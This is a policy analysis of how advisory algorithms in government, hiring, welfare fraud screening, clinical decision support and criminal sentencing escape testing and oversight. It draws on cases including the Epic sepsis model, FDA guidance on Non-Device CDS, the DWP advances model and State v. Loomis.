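In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the tool did not form the principal basis for a decision. Nine were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and the downgraded tools included machine learning that triages threats at FBI field offices. Triage is a poor fit for the "supportive" category because if the software ranks a real threat last, the harm may come before anyone has made a decision about it.

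The Department of Health and Human Services labelled two of its nearly 450 AI uses high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* One of its tools processes reports about the safety of migrant children who have left government care. In 2024 the department described a tool that would also recommend which reports to prioritise. A very similar entry for 2025 covers only extracting data and checking that forms are complete, and the department determined that this use was not high-impact. The lower label is reasonable if the department removed the ranking function, but if it only dropped ranking from the description, the tool is as risky as before. Readers can't tell from the inventory which of these happened.

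Any attempt to infer motive from these records has the same problem. They give the label, the date it changed and sometimes a reason, which Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology complained was "only two sentences long" at the health department. They don't include what officials knew about a tool's errors, or whether they tested it privately. An official dodging the work might relabel a tool just before a deadline, but so might one who had put off a proper review until it was due. The records do establish that officials have an incentive to relabel, because a short written justification can replace seven continuing obligations.

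Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that the "principal basis" wording could confuse some officials and give others a loophole (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Friedler thinks it would be easier for officials to say whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That is probably right, but that test would also cover many of the office assistants.

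The inventories also omit some tools. DHS's inspector general found that the department had initially left out 66 uses, including ICE's facial recognition system, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

### Silence in New York

New York City's hiring law gives employers similar discretion without requiring an inventory. An employer decides for itself whether its tool carries enough weight in hiring to be covered, and if it decides the tool isn't covered, it doesn't have to tell anyone.

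For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 published bias audits and 13 of the required notices to applicants. That is 5% and 3%, which looks like mass disobedience, but the study does not draw that conclusion. An employer without an audit might:

- use no covered kind of tool
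- never have heard of the law
- have decided that its tool is out of scope
- still be looking for an auditor
- have done the audit and chosen not to publish it
- have posted the audit somewhere hard to find

The study calls this situation "null compliance". Only the employer knows whether the law applies, so an outsider can't tell whether missing evidence means a breach. Two employers could run identical software but have different duties because one says it gives the score less weight. Researchers can therefore count the employers that comply but not those in breach.

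Some employers have an innocent reason for not publishing an audit. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reported that some had stopped using the tools altogether. Others have a financial reason. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year and points out that a discrimination case could cost far more, so publishing a bad audit may be riskier than publishing none. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8, the usual rule of thumb for acceptable differences in selection rates between groups. The tools may all perform that well, or employers with worse results may not have published them.

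The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance, AI Audits USA reports. So at least some of the silence was probably non-compliance, although the instances were only potential and 32 companies are a small sample. The Comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, says the city had particular trouble finding violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits. Applicants most need a regulator's help in those cases.

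### A measured disparity and a human safeguard

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions evaluates one of its advisory systems and publishes some of the results. New claimants of Universal Credit, a welfare benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment. The system, a machine-learning model, scores these requests for fraud risk and refers the riskiest to staff, who decide whether to pay.

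An internal DWP analysis in February 2024 found statistically significant disparities for every protected characteristic it examined. DWP had no immediate concerns about unfair treatment, partly because "it is always a human" who decides. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* pointed out that the analysis did not mention automation bias.

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) covers the year to March 2025 in more detail. It compares groups by how often the model refers their requests and how often staff then reject those requests. A value of 1 in the table means no difference from the comparison group.

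| Group | Compared with | Relative chance of referral | Relative chance that staff reject a referred request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |

The model was 2.8 times as likely to refer a request from someone aged 55 to 65 as one from someone aged 35 to 44, but staff were much less likely to reject the older group's referred requests. The older group was therefore more than 2.8 times as likely to be referred needlessly, meaning that staff then approved the request. Referrals were about as accurate for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals, but non-UK nationals were still more than twice as likely to be referred needlessly.

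DWP called the human decision the "ultimate safeguard", concluded that concerns about discrimination were minimal, and kept the model running. It also acknowledged that the model was not working as well as expected for some age groups and promised to retrain it. Its position has some support, because a needless referral typically delayed payment by one day and staff can't simply defer to the model. They don't see the risk score or know that the model made the referral, and their caseload includes a control group. This is a much better design than showing them a score and asking them to be careful.

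But the human decision can't correct a disparity in who gets referred, because the referral has already happened. DWP also uses that decision to measure the model's accuracy. It counts a referral as correct if staff reject the request, so when an employee turns down a legitimate claimant, DWP counts the error as a success for the model. Claimants can appeal, but DWP would need an independent check on a sample of rejections to find out how common such errors are.

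DWP told MPs in December 2025 that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 rejected requests. The department credits its wider fraud controls with preventing much larger losses.

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into the model and closed the matter in August 2026. In *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA says DWP showed it that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. That doesn't explain the 2.27, because a model that doesn't use nationality can still refer foreign nationals more often if its other inputs are correlated with nationality. The IMA was satisfied with the safeguards as a whole, but part of its evidence was classified and it could not publish the details.

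## How much testing does clinical decision support escape?

US device law doesn't require developers of some clinical decision support (CDS) software to test whether its advice is correct. The 21st Century Cures Act excluded this software from the definition of a device, in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls it Non-Device CDS.

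### The four criteria

The agency's current reading of the section is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January 2026. To qualify, software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
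3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease. Software that advises patients does not qualify.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the developer does not intend the professional to "rely primarily" on it.

The first two criteria concern the type of data. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but a series of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, so software that analyses the series is a device. Most of the disputes are about the other two criteria, which concern the relationship between the software and the doctor.

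A company usually needs the FDA's permission before it sells a moderate-risk device. It submits evidence that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, or goes through a fuller review if there is no such product. It must also run a quality system that includes validating the design. After the sale, it must report any death or serious injury that the device may have caused, and any malfunction that would likely cause one if it happened again. The FDA requires none of this from developers of Non-Device CDS. They decide for themselves whether a product meets the criteria, and they don't have to tell the agency.

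Regulating software as a device doesn't guarantee good evidence either. *Not All AI Health Tools With Regulatory Authorization Are Clinically Validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) found no published clinical validation data for 226 of 521 AI devices that the FDA had authorised. So the review that an exempt developer avoids is often less demanding than a clinical trial. The exemption from reporting malfunctions may matter more, because those reports are the main way the FDA would learn about errors after a product goes on sale.

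Congress allowed the Secretary of Health and Human Services to bring exempt software back under regulation if the Secretary finds that a software function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The Secretary must allow a period for comment before issuing a final order. But the Secretary would need evidence of those consequences, and developers of exempt software have no duty to supply it.

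### Single recommendations and urgent ones

The FDA reads the third criterion as covering software that offers options, such as a list of treatments in order of priority. Software that gives one specific output or directive does not meet the criterion, even when only one option makes medical sense. In January 2026 the FDA announced enforcement discretion for those cases, meaning that it does not intend to enforce the device requirements if the software meets the criteria in every other respect.

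The FDA's examples include a tool that recommends a particular antibiotic and one that estimates the risk of dying within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant. The FDA still considers such software outside the statutory exclusion, but has chosen not to enforce its requirements against it. The agency could reverse that choice by revising its guidance, whereas only Congress could repeal the exclusion. While the current policy stands, the developer is in much the same position as one whose product is exempt.

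The guidance pairs many of these examples with a similar tool that the FDA does intend to regulate. For example, the FDA extends enforcement discretion to a tool that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and the blood level of a hormone. The agency intends to regulate a tool with the same functionality that predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

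The FDA treats software for critical, time-sensitive decisions as a device because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. It also cites automation bias, which can lead a doctor to follow wrong advice or to do nothing because no alert appeared. The FDA says this bias increases when a situation requires urgent action. It therefore treats an alarm for sepsis or stroke as a device. That seems to describe Duke's Sepsis Watch, whose developers had worked to qualify for the exclusion from the device definition. The guidance gives no general cut-off for what counts as urgent. In its risk-prediction examples, 24 hours is urgent and 90 days is not, which leaves developers to judge the cases in between.

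It makes sense to be strict about urgent decisions, but having time to review a prediction doesn't give a doctor the means to check it. Suppose the long-range tool puts a patient's risk at 7% and the true figure is 14%. The doctor can confirm that the blood pressure is right and that the tool used reasonable factors, but neither check would expose the error. The patient's later health wouldn't expose it either, since a patient with either risk will probably have no event. To find the error, someone would have to compare the tool's predictions for several hundred patients with their outcomes. The FDA's guidance doesn't require the tool's developer to do this validation.

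### Describing a validation without having to do one

The FDA instead recommends disclosure. To meet the fourth criterion, the software or its labelling should describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the general method, the data behind it, and the results of clinical studies "conducted to validate" it. The aim is to let a doctor judge how well the tool is likely to work for a particular patient. The software should also point out missing or unexpected data.

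A developer who follows this advice in full will have run some studies, since it calls for describing their results. But the FDA explains that "should" in its guidance means recommended, not required, and developers may use another approach if it still enables independent review. The FDA also sets no minimum result, so a label that accurately reported a sensitivity of 30% would satisfy the recommendation as well as one that reported 90%.

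Two of the FDA's examples show the difference. One tool is for patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung condition, and the other is for women who have just had their annual mammogram. Both give a doctor a list of follow-up options, and neither is for urgent use. In both cases, the FDA assumes the doctor has the time and training to assess the underlying studies.

| | COPD tool | Mammogram tool |
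|---|---|---|
| Input | Age and average number of steps per day | The medical record, including the latest mammogram report |
| Evidence in the FDA's example | "any validation studies, as appropriate" | Training on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, with summary performance based on cancers found later |
| What the doctor can see | The inputs, a summary of the method, a comparison with similar patients, and gaps in the data | The tool's purpose and outputs, but not its exact inputs, the details of the validation data, or the variables behind a recommendation |
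| Status | Non-Device CDS | Device |

The FDA would regulate the mammogram tool, even though it visibly has more evidence behind it. Its developer could avoid regulation without running another study, by disclosing the inputs, dataset details and main variables. The developer of the COPD tool might have no validation studies to summarise, and the words "any" and "as appropriate" allow for that. The FDA wrote these examples to illustrate one criterion at a time, not to rank products by danger, and a needless lung test usually matters less than a missed cancer. Even so, each tool's legal status depends on what its developer explains.

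A second pair of programs searches a database of clinical studies and ranks treatments for a patient, one for cancer and one for depression. The cancer program gives the doctor full reports of the studies and identifies those that best match the patient, so the FDA counts it as Non-Device CDS. The depression program does neither, so it is a device. Neither classification depends on how often the program ranks treatments correctly.

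A doctor who can read the studies behind a ranking can disagree with it for a good reason, and publishing the details of a dataset exposes a developer to criticism if the data are poor. Disclosure can therefore push developers to test, but only if someone reads the label and is willing to reject the product because of it.

### The developers' objection

Many developers think the FDA regulates too much of this software, and they have a reasonable legal argument. The statutory exemption, as quoted in FDA Law Blog's *21st Century Cures Act Clarifies (And Somewhat Reduces) Regulation* (2017), covers software for "supporting or providing recommendations" to a health professional. It doesn't require the software to give several recommendations at once, and it doesn't mention urgency.

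In September 2022 the FDA issued final guidance that read both limits into the third criterion. National Law Review described time-critical decisions and the distinction between recommendations and directives as additional factors. The FDA also treated a risk score for a specific disease as a specific output, which made many common calculators look like devices. The law firm Cooley (2023) called the result a "big shift" and noted that the agency's earlier drafts had cited the same statutory language. Another firm titled its note *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* (2022). In early 2023 the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, petitioned the FDA to rescind the guidance.

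The Federation of American Hospitals had made the same complaint before the 2022 text, arguing that a previous draft of the FDA's policy strayed from the statute and warning that over-regulation could deprive patients of the software's benefits (FAH, 2020). The objection to the rule on single recommendations is particularly strong, because a developer whose software had found the one right antibiotic could have escaped regulation by adding a second, worse option that would help nobody.

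The FDA's position on urgency is easier to defend, but under the fourth criterion rather than the third. The fourth requires that the developer does not intend the doctor to rely primarily on the recommendation. If a nurse has two minutes to act on an alarm, the nurse probably has little else to rely on. The FDA seems to have accepted much of this reasoning. In January 2026 it removed time-critical decisions from its explanation of the third criterion and kept them under the fourth, although many of its examples still cite both.

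So developers got most of what they wanted on single recommendations, but only through enforcement policy. Courts don't have to accept either side's reading of the statute. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, federal judges interpret ambiguous statutes themselves instead of deferring to the agency that administers them.

### The European rule

Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Devices Regulation puts software in class IIa or higher if it provides information used in decisions about diagnosis or treatment, a role that helps software qualify for exemption in the United States. The class rises to IIb if a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm.

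A manufacturer can't certify its own device if it is in class IIa or higher. A notified body, which is an independent organisation designated by a member state, must check the device before sale. The manufacturer must also evaluate the clinical evidence, keep monitoring the product, and report serious incidents. The American COPD tool would probably be at least class IIa, because a doctor would use its output to decide whether to order a scan. Software that only stores records or retrieves a document is generally not a medical device.

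Rule 11 is expensive for small developers, and it makes little allowance for a doctor who examines the advice carefully. On 16 December 2025, the European Commission proposed a reform of the regulation. The reform would relax the classification rules for certain devices, as Trevino notes in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. It would also rewrite Rule 11 to let more software into the lower classes. The European Parliament's public health committee has largely kept the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The existing Rule 11 applies until Parliament and the member states agree on a final text.

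### A federal label that is about to disappear

For two years, the US Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies electronic health record systems, has required disclosure about predictive software whether or not the FDA regulates it. Certification is voluntary, but National Law Review reports that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors use certified products.

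ONC's HTI-1 rule created a category called predictive decision support interventions. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that the category covers software that learns relationships from training data and uses them to produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. This very broad definition includes sepsis alerts and readmission risk scores, regardless of whether the doctor is free to ignore the output or how much time is available.

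A developer that supplied such a tool as part of a certified system had to give users 31 "source attributes", often called a model card. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of them, including who developed and funded the tool, its intended and out-of-scope uses, and the data used to train and test it. Developers had until 31 December 2024 to comply. They also had to describe the tool's validation and performance and apply risk management to it. Like the FDA's labelling advice, the rule set no minimum accuracy, but its disclosures were compulsory.

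ONC has now repealed these requirements. In its proposed HTI-5 rule, it planned to remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and "fully remove" the model card requirements (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). The final rule cut only 14 criteria and revised seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*), but it still removed the model card requirements. The rule appeared on 28 October 2026, and GAO's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* gives 28 December 2026 as its main effective date, so the requirements will apply for only a few more weeks.

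At the proposal stage, ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises ONC's final reasoning that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The department expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). ONC also argues in the preamble to its final rule that lower barriers to entry will bring more competition and give hospitals and doctors more choice.

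Most commenters opposed the proposed change, and some replied that model cards were meant for the hospital staff who buy software, approve it and monitor its safety. The California Attorney General (2026), in a letter to ONC, compared the cards to nutrition labels. A doctor on a night shift quite plausibly doesn't read a model card, but a hospital committee can use it to ask why a vendor tested a model only on patients much younger than the hospital's own, and doctors benefit from the answer.

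A larger problem with the argument that safety belongs to the FDA is that the FDA, by definition, doesn't regulate Non-Device CDS. Nonalgorithmic concludes that only the nondiscrimination rule is left for it at the federal level, and a tool can treat every group equally while being wrong about all of them. Hospitals can still write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts. A large hospital system might manage that, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may not employ anyone who could interpret the vendor's answers.

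Nonalgorithmic contrasts this with WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit show that, in Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). This isn't strictly an error rate, since a cautious system might approve only the clearest cases and pass the rest to people. But because Medicare recorded both the AI's decisions and the results after review, people debating the AI's accuracy have a figure to start from.

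### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs early treatment. Epic, the largest supplier of hospital record systems in the United States, developed a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic built the model using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before anyone outside the company had published a large test of it.

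*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with a separate definition of sepsis, based on diagnosis codes and clinical signs. The study covered 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital from December 2018 to October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, or about 7%.

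At a score of 6 or more, within the range that Epic recommended for alerts, the model had a sensitivity of 33%, missing 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. It would also have raised an alert in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total. Only 12% of those patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case. The model picked out 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, but they made up only 7% of the cases.

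The study also reported the model's area under the curve, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Epic had told hospitals to expect between 0.76 and 0.83, but in Michigan it was 0.63. Different definitions of sepsis may explain part of the gap. Even so, a label with Epic's own figure would have accurately described Epic's test while giving doctors in Michigan far too much confidence in the model.

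Michigan's figure also doesn't establish how the model performs elsewhere. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, 2023) reports values from 0.55 to 0.73 for the same software at nine hospitals in one network with different patients. Performance tended to be worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and patients had more other illnesses, which is where a good alarm would be most useful.

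Performance can also shift over time. A model developed without data on COVID-19, for example, can mistake it for sepsis. Wong, Cao and colleagues reported in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021) that when the pandemic arrived in 2020, the number of alerts per day rose by 43% at 24 hospitals that used the model, even though they had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

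Another problem was that the model's inputs included orders that a doctor might place after already suspecting an infection, so its scores could partly reflect the doctor's own suspicion. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, therefore tested it using only the scores from before clinicians appeared to recognise the illness. The area under the curve fell to around 0.5. A sepsis alarm is supposed to help with these patients, whose illness nobody suspects yet.

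However, one trial suggests that the model can help when a hospital builds a good process around it. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration Using a Provider and Pharmacist Facing Sepsis Early Warning System*, randomised about 600 emergency patients in Cleveland whom the model had flagged. In one group, the alert went to doctors and a pharmacist, and in the other it stayed hidden. Patients in the first group got antibiotics after 2.3 hours on average, compared with 3 hours in the second, and they spent slightly more of the next month alive and out of hospital. This supports part of the argument for exemption, that a mediocre tool can improve a good team's work. But the trial was small and took place at a single hospital, and the hospital learned that the alerts were worth having only by evaluating them.

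Epic overhauled its sepsis model in 2022. The news site STAT reported that the company had changed the inputs and adopted a more standard definition of when sepsis begins. Epic also advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients' data before using it. Local training is probably an improvement, but it makes published studies harder to apply. Two hospitals may now run models with the same name but different weights, so each has to test its own because it can learn rather little from the other's results.

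Other companies have sought FDA authorisation for their software as a medical device. In 2024 the FDA authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, an AI tool from Prenosis that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis within 24 hours. This shows that a developer of this kind of software can get through the FDA's review, but not that every developer of a useful alarm could afford to.

### How many hospitals check for themselves

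If neither the FDA nor the developer has to test a model, the task falls to the hospital. *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and most of those got them from the company that supplied their records system. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on data from their own health system, and only 44% had tested them for bias.

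Hospitals reported more evaluation the following year. ONC's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those hospitals, roughly four-fifths said they evaluated it for accuracy, about three-quarters said they evaluated it for bias, and a similar share reported some monitoring after the models went into use. The two publications may have counted answers slightly differently, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

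The hospitals also reported these answers themselves. A hospital could say yes after testing one of its twelve models, or after someone spent a week comparing a few dozen alerts with patients' charts. The surveys don't include error rates or the number of hospitals that changed or dropped a model because of what they found. Still, many hospitals clearly do evaluate software without a federal rule requiring it. The voluntary system mainly fails the patients of hospitals with less money and fewer analysts. Both surveys also predate the repeal of the model cards, which gave a hospital's evaluators some of the information they needed.

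### Advice from general-purpose language models

The four criteria assume that a developer knows what the software will produce. A language model can answer almost any medical question, and the form of its answer may change with the wording of the request. It might list four possible diagnoses for one doctor and tell another to give a particular drug immediately.

In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like decision support*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) gave GPT-4 and Llama 3 a range of clinical scenarios, along with text from the FDA's guidance and instructions to stay within the criteria for Non-Device CDS. The models generally stayed within the criteria for preventive care, but in emergency scenarios they readily gave specific diagnoses or treatment instructions, which the FDA regards as the output of a device. At the time, the FDA had not authorised any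 language model for clinical decision support.

Both models are now old. Newer ones follow instructions much better, which might keep them inside the criteria more reliably but wouldn't make their advice correct. The study measured whether the output had the form of device software, not whether a doctor who followed it would have harmed anyone. A brief, accurate instruction to give adrenaline would count as device-like, while a list of four wrong diagnoses would not.

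The FDA's approach also depends on what a developer intends the software to do. A company that markets a chatbot for drafting letters has not obviously made a medical device, even if doctors ask it about drug doses every day. If the same company sells a version to hospitals as a diagnostic aid, it has to consider all four criteria. The fourth is difficult to meet because the developer would need to explain the basis for answers to questions it has not foreseen, and could describe validation results only for the kinds of question it had tested.

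## What happened when courts treated recidivism scores as one factor among several?

A recidivism score estimates how likely someone is to commit another crime. Unlike many medical devices, which need FDA approval, these scores don't need approval from any US agency before courts use them. How much testing a score gets depends on legislatures, corrections departments and judges.

The leading American ruling on the use of recidivism scores at sentencing is *State v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), written by Justice Ann Walsh Bradley for the Wisconsin Supreme Court. It concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that compares a defendant with people who have similar histories and gives a score from one to ten. A defence expert likened it to car insurance, where an insurer can know that a group of drivers has more crashes without knowing whether a particular driver will have one. Because COMPAS also relies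 on group data, a young, unemployed man with an early first arrest can get a high score for violence without ever having committed a violent offence.

To validate a score locally, researchers take people who were released at least two years ago, work out from old records what each would have scored, and check who reoffended. The test leaves out people who stayed in prison, since they had no chance to reoffend. As with the sepsis model, one result is the area under the curve, which here measures how well the scores separate people who reoffended from people who didn't.

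The other result is calibration, or whether the predicted rates match the actual ones. If 100 people each have a predicted risk of 20% and only ten reoffend, the tool has predicted twice the actual rate. A tool used in a new state can still rank people correctly but be badly calibrated, because crime and policing differ between states.

### Eric Loomis's sentence

Wisconsin prosecutors said Loomis drove the car in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five offences. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Under the plea deal, the judge could still consider the dismissed charges.

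The state's Department of Corrections prepared a presentence report and attached a COMPAS assessment, which rated Loomis high risk on all three scales. The report included a warning against using the scores to decide how harsh a sentence should be or whether to send someone to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless cited the scores as a factor in choosing the sentence. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his history, and the risk assessment.

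Loomis asked to be resentenced, arguing that he couldn't challenge the accuracy of COMPAS because its developer, Northpointe, treated the formula as a trade secret. His expert testified that the judge didn't know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge answered that he had used the score only to corroborate other findings, and that without it the sentence "would have been exactly the same."

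The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this and upheld the sentence. Loomis's lawyer had conceded that he wouldn't have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS, so the result is easy to defend on these facts. But an appeal court can't check what a judge would have done without seeing the score. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, which left the ruling in place.

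### One factor, with five warnings

The Wisconsin court held that judges may consider a COMPAS score but may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The score also can't be the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Judges may use the score for purposes such as diverting low-risk offenders from prison and setting the conditions of probation.

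The permitted uses are hard to separate from the forbidden ones. A judge who decides, partly because of the score, that someone can't be supervised safely will usually send that person to prison. "Determinative" is also a more permissive test than the federal test of "a principal basis." A score could be one of three main reasons for ruling out probation, as it seemed to be at Loomis's sentencing, without determining the outcome.

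The court also required every presentence report with a COMPAS score to state these limits and include five written warnings. The right-hand column below adds what a judge would need to act on each warning.

| The court's warning | What a judge would need |
|---|---|
| Trade secrecy has prevented disclosure of how COMPAS weighs factors or determines scores | The weights, or at least the answers that raised this defendant's score most |
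| Scores rest on group data and identify high-risk groups, not a particular high-risk individual | The share of people with this score who reoffend |
| Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk | The size of any such disparity in Wisconsin |
| COMPAS uses a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation for Wisconsin; tools need constant monitoring and updating as populations change | Reoffending rates in Wisconsin for each score |
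| COMPAS was meant for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing | Evidence of its accuracy for people awaiting sentence |

Wisconsin chose COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012 and still had no validation study of its own four years later. Bradley wrote that jurisdictions using such tools "must ensure they have the capacity" to maintain them and monitor their accuracy. But the court required only that judges be told the study was missing. It didn't order the Department of Corrections to do one or make one a condition of using the score. The warning must change if anyone completes a study, but the ruling sets no deadline.

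Results from other states gave good reason to want one. New York found that COMPAS predicted reoffending satisfactorily. A 2007 study for California's prison system found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there, or that different assessors would rate the same person consistently. Another California study, in 2010, concluded that it was reliable. COMPAS's general recidivism scale reached the conventional standard of 0.70, but its violence scale did not.

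An analysis of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were far more likely than white ones to have been rated higher risk. Northpointe disputed the analysis, arguing that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. Both claims can be true. Suppose that 60% of people rated "high" reoffend and 20% of those rated "low" do, whatever their race. In one group of 100, the tool rates 50 people high, so 20 of the 60 people who don't reoffend (33%) are rated high. In another group of 100, it rates only 20 people high, so 8 of the 72 who don't reoffend (11%) are rated high. A high rating means the same risk in both groups, but people who don't reoffend are three times as likely to be rated high in the first. A validation study can measure both, but its results don't determine which matters more.

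### Discounting an error nobody has measured

The best defence of the ruling is that judges have to predict danger with or without COMPAS. Bradley cited an earlier Wisconsin decision warning judges about conclusions that "seem to be intuitively correct at the moment." Nobody had measured how often those intuitions were wrong, so if the court had excluded the score until someone validated it, judges would have relied on predictions that were even less tested. Loomis could also check the 21 questions and answers listed in his COMPAS report, such as his number of previous arrests, and could argue that other facts made the score misleading.

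This is a decent argument for letting judges see the score, but it doesn't justify leaving the score untested. The state could have checked the score against its own records, which is much easier than measuring a judge's intuition. Checking the answers also wouldn't reveal a mistake in the formula or a scale that overstated risk in Wisconsin.

The warning about validation doesn't help a judge much. Suppose 60% of people with the top score reoffend in the national sample. The figure for Wisconsin might be 45% or 70%. A judge who knows only that there has been no local study can't tell whether to adjust the estimate up or down, or by how much. The judge could ignore the score, but the court wanted judges to be able to use it.

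The court also expected judges to disregard scores that conflicted with other facts, as corrections staff were supposed to do. The Department of Corrections predicted that its staff would disagree with tools like COMPAS in about 10% of cases because of circumstances the tools didn't capture. This expected override rate doesn't measure how often the scores were wrong. A probation officer may notice that a defendant has become too ill to commit another burglary, but may not notice an error that affects all defendants, such as every score being ten points too high.

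There is some tension in the court's reasoning too. The court defended COMPAS because more complete information helps judges reach an individual sentence, but it upheld this sentence largely because the score had made no difference. A useful score must sometimes change a sentence, and in those cases its accuracy matters.

### Laws that require repeated validation

California took a different approach to the scores that judges see when deciding whether to release someone before trial. Under Senate Bill 36, passed in 2019, a pretrial services agency that uses such a tool had to validate it by July 2021 and must revalidate it at least every three years. The agency must measure how accurately the tool predicts missed court dates and new offences, and test it for bias by sex, race or ethnicity. It must also publish the validation studies and the weight given to each item. These duties apply even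 though judges are free to disregard the score. The law doesn't set a minimum accuracy, so an agency can keep using a tool that performs poorly in validation.

Congress required even more frequent checks on PATTERN, the tool the Federal Bureau of Prisons uses to rate prisoners' risk. Under the First Step Act of 2018, the Justice Department must review, validate and publish its assessment system every year. PATTERN is less advisory than COMPAS because some consequences follow directly from the rating. Eligible prisoners can earn 10 days of credit towards early release or transfer for every 30 days in which they meet the conditions. Those who stay at minimum or low risk over two consecutive assessments earn 15 days instead of 10. Medium- and high-risk prisoners must also petition the warden to have their credits applied, according to *Federal Prisons* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit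 office.

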